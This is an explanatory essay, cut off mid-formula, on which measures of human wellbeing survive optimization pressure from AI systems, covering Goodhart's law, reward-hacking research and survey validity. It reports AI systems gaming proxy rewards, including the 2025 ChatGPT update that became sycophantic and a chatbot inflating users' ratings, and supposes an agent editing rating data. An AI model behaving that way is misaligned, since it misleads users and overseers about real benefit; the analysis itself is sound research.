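# Which measures of human wellbeing survive optimization pressure from AI systems

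## What does it mean for a measure of wellbeing to survive optimization?

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. Nobody can observe it directly, so psychologists, economists and statistical offices rely on measures, which are scores meant to track it, such as an answer from 0 to 10 on a life-satisfaction question, a count of smiles in a video, or the number of evenings someone spends with friends. Researchers test these measures in surveys and laboratories, where usually nobody is trying hard to raise the scores.

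Companies train chatbots on their users' reactions, and some research groups train them on estimates of how users feel. *Position* (2026), a paper on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), argues that providers should offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term wellbeing, because the answer a user wants to hear often differs from the one that serves them best. Such a mode needs a numerical measure of wellbeing to optimize. Optimization pressure is how strongly a developer trains, selects or rewards a system for raising that measure. A distortion is a rise in the measure that does not come from a rise in wellbeing.

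### Three accounts of wellbeing

Whether a rise in a measure counts as distortion depends partly on what wellbeing is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry credits Derek Parfit with the usual division of theories of wellbeing into three branches.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give you the experiences you most valued for the rest of your life, without your knowing that none of it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Hedonists can reply that the refusal comes from a useful habit of mind, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who believe other things matter too.

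Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The experience machine is not a problem for this view, since someone who wants to write a great novel does not want merely to seem to have written one. The view also suited economists, who could infer preferences from choices without measuring mental states. But Parfit described a free, unlimited drug that gives no pleasure, creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and causes severe suffering if you skip it. If wellbeing were a simple tally of satisfied desires, you would have reason to start taking it. An app that creates the urge to open it is similar. One response is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole. Life satisfaction is closely related to this view, because a person who judges their life satisfactory is roughly judging that it matches what they want from it. Some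 philosophers think the two views are the same.

Objective list theorists say that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desires they satisfy. Critics find this elitist. A hybrid view is less open to this objection because it counts the goods on the list only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

Suppose a widower spends his evenings with an AI companion, feels better for it, and gradually stops calling his friends. A hedonist would probably say he has gained, if the good feeling lasts. On an objective list that includes friendship, he may well have lost. For a desire theorist, the answer depends on what he wants his life to look like. So a measure can survive optimization on one account of wellbeing and fail on another, although some responses, such as a man clicking "9" to be polite, are distortions on every account.

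### Three families of measure

The largest family of measures is self-report, in which people answer questions about their own feelings or lives. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, divides self-report into life evaluation (a judgment of one's life or some part of it), affect (feelings, usually at a particular time) and eudaimonia (the sense that one's activities are worthwhile and that one is competent and autonomous). By 2023, close to 90% of its member countries were asking about life satisfaction in national household surveys. The OECD treats all this as one component of wellbeing, alongside health, income, safety and social connections, so even a perfectly honest self-report would leave things out.

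Wellbeing can also be measured through facial and bodily signals, such as smiles, heart rate, skin conductance and electrical activity in the brain, which people find harder to distort than self-reports. Yetton, Revord and colleagues (2019) note in *Cognitive and Physiological Measures in Well-Being Science* that people tend to give socially desirable answers in self-reports, including by appearing happier than they are. The researchers randomly assigned 245 students to write about kind or unkind acts, and compared questionnaires with tests of memory and attention and, for 86 of the students, with bodily recordings. The questionnaires showed the expected benefit of recalling kindness, but neither the cognitive tests nor the bodily signals showed a detectable effect. The instruments may have been too crude to catch a real change in mood, or the students' answers may have changed more than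 their feelings did. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers advise against always preferring bodily measures.

The last family consists of behavioral proxies, which are things people do that researchers or companies take as signs of wellbeing, such as meeting friends, posting cheerful updates or returning to an app. Companies collect more data of this kind than of the others because their products log it anyway.

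### How an AI system comes to optimize a measure

The most direct way to optimize a measure is to train a model on it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, each reply receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user's mood as the reward. A second language model played a person with a persona, a background and a hidden intention, and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward. A small open model trained this way rose from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional support.

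That benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training did, and by default the same underlying model simulated the user in both. On everyday chit-chat, also with simulated users, the gain was smaller, from 37.8 to 62.1. Wang and colleagues note that the simulator's scores correlate with an established psychological inventory of relationships. But that correlation was found when the simulator was used for evaluation, before it was used for training, so it doesn't show whether the scores still track anything once a model has trained against them. *EIBench* (2026) describes a newer setup that separately scores how upset the simulated user is and how willing they are to trust the model, since calming someone down is different from earning their trust. The training reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

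A developer can also optimize a measure by choosing between finished versions of a model. If a company builds several candidates and releases the one that users rate highest, it has selected for ratings even if it trained none of the candidates on them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case that involved both training and selection. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Then a small A/B test, which compared the reactions of users who received the new version with everyone else's, suggested that people liked it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it within days because it had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI blames a combination of changes, so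 we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings alone contributed.

Finally, a system can plan toward a measure. Wang and colleagues told the model that its goal was to improve a friend's mood or bring the relationship closer, and one version had to think through a strategy before each reply. A capable model needs no special training for this. Anyone can put such a goal in a prompt, and the strength of the pressure then depends on how well the model can work out what will change the score.

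### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, generalized this into the familiar slogan that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* that the slogan covers at least four mechanisms. Their examples involve wind speeds, exam grades and cobras, but the mechanisms apply easily to measures of wellbeing.

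Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure equals the goal plus random error, because picking the highest score also favors lucky errors. Suppose a developer tries forty chatbot versions on a few hundred users each and keeps the one with the highest average satisfaction. The winner is probably good, but its users were probably also having a good week, so the true benefit is smaller than the measured one. This happens with any imperfect measure. If the error is simple and bell-shaped, the damage is limited because the winner is still better than average in expectation.

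Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes people outside the range in which researchers observed the relationship between a measure and wellbeing. Suppose that, among people who laugh between five and thirty times a day, those who laugh more are in better spirits. We can infer very little from this about the mood of someone whose phone makes them laugh three hundred times a day.

In causal Goodhart, intervening on a measure breaks its link to wellbeing. For example, people with close friendships may send their friends many messages. An assistant that writes and sends messages for its user will raise the message count but may not strengthen the friendships.

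The adversarial variant requires another party with its own goals. For example, a regulator might require companion apps to report their users' average mood, and a company that mainly cares about revenue might then ask users for the rating right after the chatbot has complimented them. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more people corrupt it.

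### Five ways a score can rise without wellbeing

The variants of Goodhart's law explain why the relationship between a measure and wellbeing breaks. Asking what raised a particular score helps show whether the relationship has broken for that score.

1. The person's answer or display changes. Someone who feels like a 6 reports an 8 because the chatbot has been kind to them, or smiles because smiling is polite.
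2. The standard they judge by changes. After weeks of hearing how much worse other people have it, a user gives the same life a higher number. If the number itself has come to mean something different, this is a scale shift. The case is awkward, because on a life-satisfaction account a person who sincerely expects less may really be better off.
3. The people or moments in the sample change. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 1,182 users of the chatbot platform Character.AI, and only 439 of them (37.1%) answered the second survey about a year later. If the unhappiest users are likelier to vanish, the average rises without anyone feeling better. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, and kept in their main analysis the 108 returning participants who had given up chatbots. A company's dashboard of active users would drop such people automatically.
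4. The measured part of wellbeing rises at the expense of an unmeasured part. The widower's mood is truly better, and his friendships pay for it.
5. Someone or something tampers with the instrument. An agent with access to the database could simply edit the ratings.

The fourth way is the most troublesome, because every recorded number can be accurate. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyzes it with a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which improvements draw on limited resources and the measure (the "proxy") covers only some of the features that matter. If optimization reaches the maximum, every feature outside the measure ends up at its lowest possible value, because any resources left there could still have improved the measured features slightly.

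Neth works through a case with two goods, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, where total value is $x + y$ and the budget is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best world within this budget has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers total value from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. Neth's condition for harm is that losing some unmeasured good entirely would leave the world worse than it is now, whatever happened to the other goods. Friendship and health seem to meet this condition for most people. The result covers only the end of optimization, so it doesn't show how soon the decline begins.

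### What "survive" means

A measure of wellbeing survives optimization if increases in the measure still come with increases in wellbeing when a system is selected for raising the measure. "Selected" here covers training, choosing between versions, and planning.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) provides the closest formal idea. It starts from a base policy, or ordinary way of behaving, and calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one test, which used a traffic simulator, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. When a policy was optimized for average speed, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below its starting level. Wellbeing measures fit this pattern well, with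 ordinary life as the base policy and the usual validation studies, discussed in the next section, as the evidence of correlation.

The definition also usefully excludes measures that never tracked wellbeing. If someone rewards a system for making people miserable, wellbeing will fall, but no measure of wellbeing has failed, because none was used. Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold is lenient in another respect, though. A score could double while wellbeing stayed the same, and this would not count as hacking under their definition. The measure would still not have survived in the sense used here, because increases in the score would no longer provide information about people's lives.

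*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper proves that, across all possible policies, this holds for two reward functions only in trivial cases, such as when one of them is constant. No questionnaire or smile count will meet that standard, so a wellbeing measure's survival has to be a matter of degree.

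Whether a measure survives also depends on how strongly it is optimized. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test of three versions of a chatbot, trained with no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight on predicted "Love" reactions, which users can leave on a message. Each version handled at least a million prompts. More weight brought more Love reactions, but researchers who read the conversations found that the heavily optimized version in particular had begun ending them unnecessarily. The same measure looked serviceable at one weight and visibly worse at a higher one, although Love reactions measure approval rather than wellbeing, and the evidence of distortion comes from people reading transcripts.

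Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) presents an analysis in which the outcome depends on the tails of the measurement error, meaning how often the score is far too high. If huge errors are common enough relative to huge real gains, selecting harder for high scores mostly finds errors. Further optimization then becomes useless, and with even heavier tails it becomes harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a proof that an agent with sufficiently limited abilities can improve on the status quo by pursuing even a crude proxy, while a capable enough agent pursuing such a proxy does great harm. The claim that "life satisfaction survives optimization" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which system is optimizing, how much pressure it applies and whose account of wellbeing is used.

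### A small model

A toy calculation, offered purely as an illustration, makes the trade-off concrete. A system has a fixed budget of effort to divide between real improvement $w$ and distortion $b$, with

$$w^2 + b^2 = 1.$$

The measure is $w + kb$, where $w$ is real wellbeing, $b$ is distortion, and $k$ is how much a unit of distortion raises the score compared with a unit of real improvement. A small $k$ means the measure is hard to fake.

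The score rises fastest in the direction $(1, k)$, so the best split puts $k$ units into distortion for every unit of improvement. Scaling that to fit the budget gives

$$w = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}, \qquad b = \frac{k}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}.$$

Now let each unit of distortion cost $h$ units of wellbeing, for instance because flattery leads people into bad decisions. The net change in wellbeing is

$$w - hb = \frac{1 - hk}{\sqrt{1+k^2}},$$

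which turns into a loss once $hk$ exceeds 1. With $h = 0.5$:

| $k$ | Real improvement $w$ | Distortion $b$ | Score | Net change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 3.16 | −0.16 |

The score column climbs as the last column falls. A developer who saw only scores would be most pleased with the bottom row.

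Economists who study incentive pay arrived at the same expression while working on a different problem. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, discusses George Baker's proposal to grade a performance measure by the cosine of the angle between the direction that raises the measure and the direction that raises true value. If distortion is only wasted effort ($h = 0$), that cosine is exactly $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$. Budde also shows that the grade can mislead when tasks interact. In his example, doing more of one task makes the other easier, and a skewed measure scores 1/2 on the squared cosine but 3/4 once he accounts for the interaction. Something similar could be true of chatbots. If a warm manner both inflates ratings and makes good advice easier to accept, improvement and distortion compete less than the circle $w^2 + b^2 = 1$ implies.

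The model's main simplification is that $k$ stays fixed. A larger budget then scales up $w$ and $b$ without changing their ratio, so extra effort by itself never turns a good measure bad. In practice, a system that searches harder will tend to find distortions that take less effort, which raises $k$. An estimate of $k$ from one chatbot therefore depends on both the measure and that chatbot, and it may not hold for the next chatbot.

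## How do researchers test whether a happiness measure is valid?

Researchers can check a person's reported height with a tape measure, but they have no equivalent tool for checking reported happiness. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, explains that psychologists therefore have to argue for their measures indirectly. They work out what patterns the answers should show if people are reporting something real, and then check for those patterns.

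Researchers check a happiness measure for reliability and validity. A measure is reliable to the extent that its scores are free from random error, and valid if they reflect what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too low is reliable but not valid.

### The main instruments

*The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being* (Pavot, 2018) mentions a database of more than 1,100 happiness measures, most of them single questions. The table lists some of the best-known measures.

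| Instrument | What the person does | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cantril ladder | Imagines a ladder from the worst possible life for them to the best, and picks their step | One number, 0–10 |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Rates agreement with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life" | Five ratings of 1–7, summed to 5–35 |
| PANAS (affect checklist) | Rates how strongly they have felt each of 20 states | Ten positive and ten negative ratings of 1–5, summed separately |
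| SPANE (affect checklist) | Rates how often they have had each of 12 feelings | Six positive ratings of 1–5 minus six negative ones, −24 to 24 |
| Experience sampling | Reports activity, company and feelings when a phone prompts them, several times a day | Average across prompts |
| Day Reconstruction Method | Divides a day into episodes, such as "walking the dog," and rates their feelings in each | Average across episodes, often weighted by length |
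| WHO-5 | Rates how often five statements held over two weeks, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | Five ratings of 0–5, summed and multiplied by 4 to give 0–100 |
| PERMA Profiler | Answers 23 questions, for instance on how purposeful and meaningful their life is | Ratings of 0–10, averaged over three questions for each of five areas |

The ladder and the Satisfaction with Life Scale measure life evaluation. The checklists, experience sampling and the Day Reconstruction Method measure affect. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 is closer to a mental health check, and doctors look for depression when scores are low. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. These categories resemble an objective list, but the profiler is still a self-report because people rate their own relationships.

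Researchers use experience sampling because memory is unreliable. The further back people think, the more they rely on beliefs about how they usually feel. But answering prompts all day is a nuisance. The Day Reconstruction Method is a compromise that needs only one sitting.

A valid measure also needs content validity, meaning that its items cover the right material and nothing else. The PANAS leaves out "happy" and "sad" because it follows a particular theory of emotion. The Oxford Happiness Questionnaire includes the statement "I think I look extremely attractive." Happy people may well agree with that more often, but a chatbot that praised its users' looks could raise their scores on this item even if it didn't make them happier.

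### Consistency within a questionnaire and over time

People should answer the items of a questionnaire in similar ways if the items measure the same thing. Researchers usually summarize this with Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$ between them, the standardized version is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}.$$

Five items that correlate at .50 on average give an alpha of .83. Pavot treats .70 to .75 as the minimum acceptable alpha. *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing* (Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues, 2020) reports an alpha of .89 for nine questions about mood and energy in a large Australian panel.

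A researcher can easily get a high alpha, though, by asking nearly the same question five times, and life-satisfaction scales often come close to doing this. Bored respondents who tick the same number for every item also raise alpha, as long as all the items are worded in the same direction.

The other check on reliability is to ask the same people again later. In a meta-analysis that Pavot cites, general measures of subjective wellbeing correlated with themselves at about .70 over one year and .50 over five. Part of the decline occurs because people's lives change. Panels that question the same people many times let researchers separate real change from noise, and Lucas reports reliabilities of roughly .67 to .75 for a single life-satisfaction question. In one study, people answered that question at the start and end of a one-hour interview, and the two answers correlated at only .62. However,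 both correlated about equally well with the same people's answers from earlier years, so the interview had not made the second answer less reliable. The Day Reconstruction Method gives correlations of .40 to .60 over four weeks, which is respectable for a measure based on one day.

If the average user reports a 7 and the reliability is .70, the best guess for the true level of someone who reports a 9 is about 8.4. The gap reflects random error, which causes regressional Goodhart. A company with a million users can remove most of this error by averaging their answers, but averaging doesn't remove a distortion that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction.

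### Agreement between different measures

A measure should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and agree much less with measures of different things (discriminant validity). The most useful comparison is with reports from informants, such as spouses or friends, because they don't share the respondent's way of answering questions. Lucas cites a meta-analysis in which self-reports and informant reports of wellbeing correlated at .42 on average. The two are clearly related, but each accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other. Informants miss things too, so we can't attribute all of the disagreement to errors in the self-reports.

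In the studies Lucas reviews, general questions about life agreed with informant reports at least as well as the Day Reconstruction Method did, although one might expect measures taken close to the moment to agree better. One possible reason is that people who avoid the ends of a scale do so for every episode, so averaging many ratings preserves that habit while removing other noise. Repeated questions may also lead people to exaggerate the differences between situations. Alternatively, the two kinds of measure may capture different things.

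Kettlewell and colleagues found that life satisfaction and affect shared 23% of their variance, a correlation of about .48. That seems plausible for two related but distinct parts of wellbeing. But some of the mismatch may come from the setting, because people answered the life-satisfaction question face to face with an interviewer and the affect questions on their own.

### Separating the trait from the method

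Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, and his colleague Donald Fiske proposed a way to deal with this problem in 1959. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is an invented example with happiness and sociability, each rated by the person and by a friend:

| | Happiness, self | Sociability, self | Happiness, friend | Sociability, friend |
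|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, self | .75 | | | |
| Sociability, self | .35 | .75 | | |
| Happiness, friend | .50 | .10 | .75 | |
| Sociability, friend | .10 | .50 | .35 | .75 |

The .75s are reliabilities. The .50s compare one trait across two methods, the .35s compare two traits under one method, and the .10s compare two traits across two methods. Happy people may be slightly more sociable, which would explain the .10s. The jump from .10 to .35 has to come from the shared method. For example, someone who likes to make a good impression will rate themselves as both happy and sociable. Campbell and Fiske mainly required that the same-trait correlations (.50) be substantial and exceed both the .35s and the .10s, and this matrix meets that requirement.

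A simple model reproduces these numbers. Let $t$ be the share of a score's variance that comes from the trait, $m$ the share from the method, and $\rho$ the true correlation between the two traits. Assume that a friend's rating habits are unrelated to the person's own.

| Correlation | Formula | Questionnaire A ($t=.50$, $m=.25$) | Questionnaire B ($t=.20$, $m=.55$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | $t+m$ | .75 | .75 |
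| Same trait, different methods | $t$ | .50 | .20 |
| Different traits, same method | $\rho t+m$ | .35 | .59 |
| Different traits, different methods | $\rho t$ | .10 | .04 |

Both columns use $\rho=.20$. The two questionnaires look equally good on reliability alone, but B mostly measures how people fill in questionnaires.

Friends' ratings depend partly on what the person tells them. If someone puts on a cheerful front, both the questionnaire score and the friend's rating may be too high, which makes $t$ look larger than it is. The value of $m$ describes only how much people's answering habits differ at present. It doesn't measure how easily a chatbot could change those habits, so it doesn't show how much room a chatbot has to inflate the score.

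### Response to life events

If life-satisfaction answers reflect people's lives, they should fall when something terrible happens. Unemployment is the most thoroughly studied case. People without jobs report lower satisfaction, but unhappy people may also be more likely to lose their jobs. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* describes how economists used German panel data to address this problem. They compared each person's answers across years, later looked at workers who had lost their jobs because a company closed, and still found that satisfaction fell. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, found little evidence that German men got used to being unemployed.

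After the death of a spouse, reported wellbeing drops and then recovers over about seven years, perhaps incompletely, according to the panel studies summarized in *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife*. Recovery from disability is slow and may also be incomplete, especially when the disability is severe. Lucas's own 2007 analysis of German and British panels put the initial drop after disability at between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of this field.

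These findings overturned an older view. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) describes how psychologists believed for decades that people return to a largely inherited level of happiness whatever happens to them. If happiness scores had behaved that way, they would have been nearly useless for detecting lasting harm. Recovery in a score is still hard to interpret, because a widow who goes from 5 back to 7 may feel better or may be using the scale differently. The next section discusses the second possibility.

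Life events also change some parts of wellbeing more than others. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined longitudinal data on 65,911 people and found that most events had stronger and more consistent effects on life evaluation than on affect. In the Australian panel, marriage, childbirth and retirement raised life satisfaction but did not change affect overall. Separation, serious illness or injury, and major financial losses lowered both. A developer scoring an assistant's advice about having children would therefore get different results using life satisfaction than using affect.

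In that panel, being fired had little effect of its own once Kettlewell and colleagues accounted for other events, such as financial losses. This need not contradict the research on unemployment, since some people who are fired soon find other work, and lost income may cause much of the harm to those who don't.

### Prediction of later outcomes

Researchers can also check a rating against what people do next. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used roughly 700,000 observations from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia to test whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital in the next. They then compared the predictive power of that single rating with the combined predictive power of a set of socioeconomic variables,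 including income, education and marital status.

The satisfaction number predicted better than the socioeconomic variables in 9 of 12 comparisons, including all six about jobs and partners. The margins were mostly small. For separations in the UK, the model with satisfaction explained 19.2% of the variance and the socioeconomic model 18.0%. For British job changes, the figures were 4.4% and 2.0%. For Australian house moves, the socioeconomic model explained more, at 22.0% compared with 19.5%. In most cases, the likelihood of leaving also fell roughly in a straight line as satisfaction rose, which is some evidence that people treat the steps of the scale as roughly equal.

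These ratings cover particular parts of life, so the study is more direct evidence for questions about jobs and marriages than for the ladder. Some respondents may also have decided to leave before they answered. Still, this kind of evidence has an advantage over brain scans and blood tests. As Kaiser and Oswald argue, a researcher can identify happiness in the brain only by first trusting what people say about how they feel.

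The evidence on health is harder to interpret. Low life satisfaction predicts suicidal behavior, and a meta-analysis by Yoichi Chida and Andrew Steptoe (2008) found about 18% lower mortality among initially healthy people with higher positive wellbeing. But illness can cause both unhappiness and death. When Bette Liu and colleagues (2016) followed about 700,000 British women and adjusted for their health at the start, happiness no longer predicted mortality. This is a serious problem for the claim that happiness lengthens life, but a much smaller one for the validity of the measures, because answers that vary with illness carry information about people's lives.

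### What the OECD recommends

Since 2013 the OECD has published guidelines to help national statistical offices choose their questions. The first edition had five core questions, which covered life satisfaction, whether people feel the things they do are worthwhile, and how happy, worried and depressed they felt yesterday. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) reduces the core questions to three, all answered from 0 to 10. The main one, which a survey should use if it has room for only one, is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" The other two cover how worthwhile people's activities feel and how much pain they have had over the past week.

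The OECD still considers the questions about yesterday's feelings valid, and keeps them in a longer module. It dropped them from the core module partly because any one day can be unusual, so a survey needs at least 2,000 respondents, and ideally 5,000, for unusual days to average out. The OECD chose the pain question because pain is one affective state that works well as a single item, not as a summary of affect.

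OECD (2025) describes a consensus that data on subjective well-being are meaningful for outcomes that matter to policymakers, and says its 2013 review of reliability and validity still holds. It acknowledges a prominent critique by the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, who argued that comparisons of average happiness can reverse depending on how far apart the answers are assumed to be, but it finds the published replies persuasive. It is more cautious about questions that use the word "worthwhile," which in some languages came across as asking about achievements, and about single questions on hope, which are fairly new. Smith, Frieling and colleagues, in *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being*, review the concern that research has concentrated on people in wealthier countries.

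Much of the practical advice in the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) is about avoiding accidental influence on people's answers. It tells survey designers to keep the exact wording, ask about wellbeing early in the survey after neutral questions such as age, and never let one household member answer for another. It also recommends checking for people who give the same answer to every question, but notes that this can't remove subtler pressures to look good. The survey method also affects answers, since people report higher wellbeing by phone than in person.

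### Nobody was steering the answers

A statistical office gains nothing when a respondent answers 9 instead of 4, so the correlations used to validate happiness measures come from settings where nobody was trying to raise the scores. They may not hold when an AI system is optimized to raise them.

The usual statistics would also miss some simple forms of steering, because adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves every correlation unchanged. Suppose a companion app got all its users to report life satisfaction 1.5 points higher without changing anything else about their lives. Alpha, the retest correlation, the agreement with friends' ratings and the multitrait-multimethod matrix would all look as good as before, apart from the effects of some bunching near the top of the scale. Satisfaction would also predict job changes as well as before. But people who reported a 7 would now quit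 their jobs as often as people who reported a 5.5 did before the app, and a researcher would notice this only by comparing quit rates at each score with the old ones.

The retest correlation would probably fall if the app moved some users' answers more than others', but it would also fall if the app had really improved only some users' lives. The coefficients in this section come mostly from people who answered a survey for researchers or a statistical office, often once a year. We can't infer from them what the same people would report after months of talking to a chatbot trained to raise their scores.

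## How can self-reported happiness change when wellbeing does not?

A person's rating of their life can go up or down while their life stays the same, because each step in answering the question can change the number. The person has to work out what the question means, think of relevant things, weigh them up and choose a number. *The temperature effect on perceived income* describes these four steps as the classical model of how people answer surveys. Respondents also decide how much to admit to whoever is asking. Tourangeau and Rasinski use the answering process to predict when earlier questions in a survey will affect later ones.

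### Understanding the question

The Cantril ladder lets people decide what their best possible life would be, but its wording influences what they think of. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 1,581 British adults one of five versions of the question, then asked them to describe the top of the scale in their own words. With the original version, 17.3% of those words concerned power or money. Removing the ladder image lowered this by 6 percentage points, and removing both the image and the words "bottom" and "top" lowered it by 10.3 points. People asked about the most harmonious life mentioned relationships and peace of mind more often.

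The researchers also asked which level people would like to be at. The average was 8.4 with the ladder and 8.9 without it, and fewer than a third of those who saw the ladder wanted a 10. A system built to maximize the score would therefore push many people past the level they say they want.

*What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, 2021) documents that economists make inconsistent assumptions about which parts of life, what period and whose happiness people have in mind when they answer happiness questions, sometimes when using the same dataset. A user who has just spent an hour telling a chatbot about their children may interpret a question about "your life" as mostly about their children.

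### Recalling the evidence

People in a bad mood may remember more bad things, and then judge their lives by what they remember. The best-known evidence that a passing mood can affect how people judge their whole lives is a 1983 study by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, in which people reported higher life satisfaction on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the weather before asking, apparently because people could then blame the rain for their mood.

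Later researchers have had trouble finding this effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes an analysis of about a million Americans in which Lucas and Lawless (2014) found no effect of weather on life satisfaction. Defenders of the original study argue that it used unusual days, such as the first sunny days of spring, and that ordinary weather is too familiar to matter. But according to Data Colada, the rainy days drove the original result, and they came well into a stretch of rain. Lucas and Lawless also looked at unseasonable days and days that differed from the recent weather.

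Some large datasets do show that weather affects reported life satisfaction. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, found a statistically significant effect in two Canadian health surveys, and it was larger for women and for people in poor health. PsyPost's *Can sunshine make you happier?* reports on a study in which same-day sunshine had a larger effect on people who worked outdoors. Sunshine may really improve a farmer's day, so this isn't all distortion, but one day should hardly change how someone rates their whole life.

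Schwarz and his colleague Fritz Strack used findings like the weather study to argue that people have no stable inner level of wellbeing to report, and instead work out an answer when someone asks. According to Replication Index, a blog that audits psychological research, the evidence for this is weak and selectively cited. Life-satisfaction answers are also stable from one year to the next, which suggests that people aren't mostly improvising. We can't infer much about chatbots from any of this, though, because a chatbot can learn what cheers up a particular user, whereas rain affects a whole city at once.

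### Judging against whatever comes to mind

On April 6, 2009, Americans' average score on the Cantril ladder jumped by an amount that would normally require income per person to more than double, though incomes had not doubled. In *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, Deaton traced the jump to a single question that the polling company Gallup had added to its daily survey of 1,000 people.

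Gallup had been asking political questions immediately before the ladder. In early January 2009, it began asking them of only a randomly chosen half of respondents, and that half placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower than the rest. Becoming unemployed lowers a person's answer by only slightly more than that, and Deaton calculates that three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average by as much. On April 6, Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal lives, and the gap fell to less than 0.1.

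About 16 questions later, people who had heard the political questions were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. Reports of smiling, enjoyment and happiness on the previous day didn't differ between the halves, although slightly more people in the politics half reported stress. Questions about yesterday's feelings may be harder to influence this way, but they also came later in the interview, when the effect may have worn off.

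A statistician can't correct such data by adding 0.6 to everyone's score, because the effect differs between people. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that a question about the country's direction lowered people's evaluations of their own lives only if they disapproved of that direction. The political questions also raised the evaluations of the elderly relative to those of other age groups.

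Reminders can raise or lower people's answers. Someone who has just thought about their good marriage may rate their life in general more highly, an effect survey researchers call assimilation. Someone who has just remembered a wonderful holiday may give a lower rating because the present seems dull by comparison, which researchers call contrast. Pollsters want to avoid both effects, but a system rewarded for high scores would do better by learning which reminders raise each user's ratings.

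### Choosing a number

Two people who feel equally satisfied may pick different numbers. Researchers usually correct for this with an anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented person whose life every respondent rates. If you give the invented person a 5 and your neighbor gives her a 7, your neighbor probably uses higher numbers than you do, so the researcher lowers your neighbor's rating of their own life. Deaton and others have objected that people differ in how much they sympathize with the invented person, and that they fill in missing details from their own lives.

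Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, added calibration questions that don't involve anyone's life, such as how dark a gray circle looks from 0 to 100. Everyone sees the same circle, so differences in the answers mostly reflect differences in how people use numbers. In a sample of 3,358 online workers, the researchers could describe each person's habits fairly well with a straight line,

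$$r = a + bs,$$

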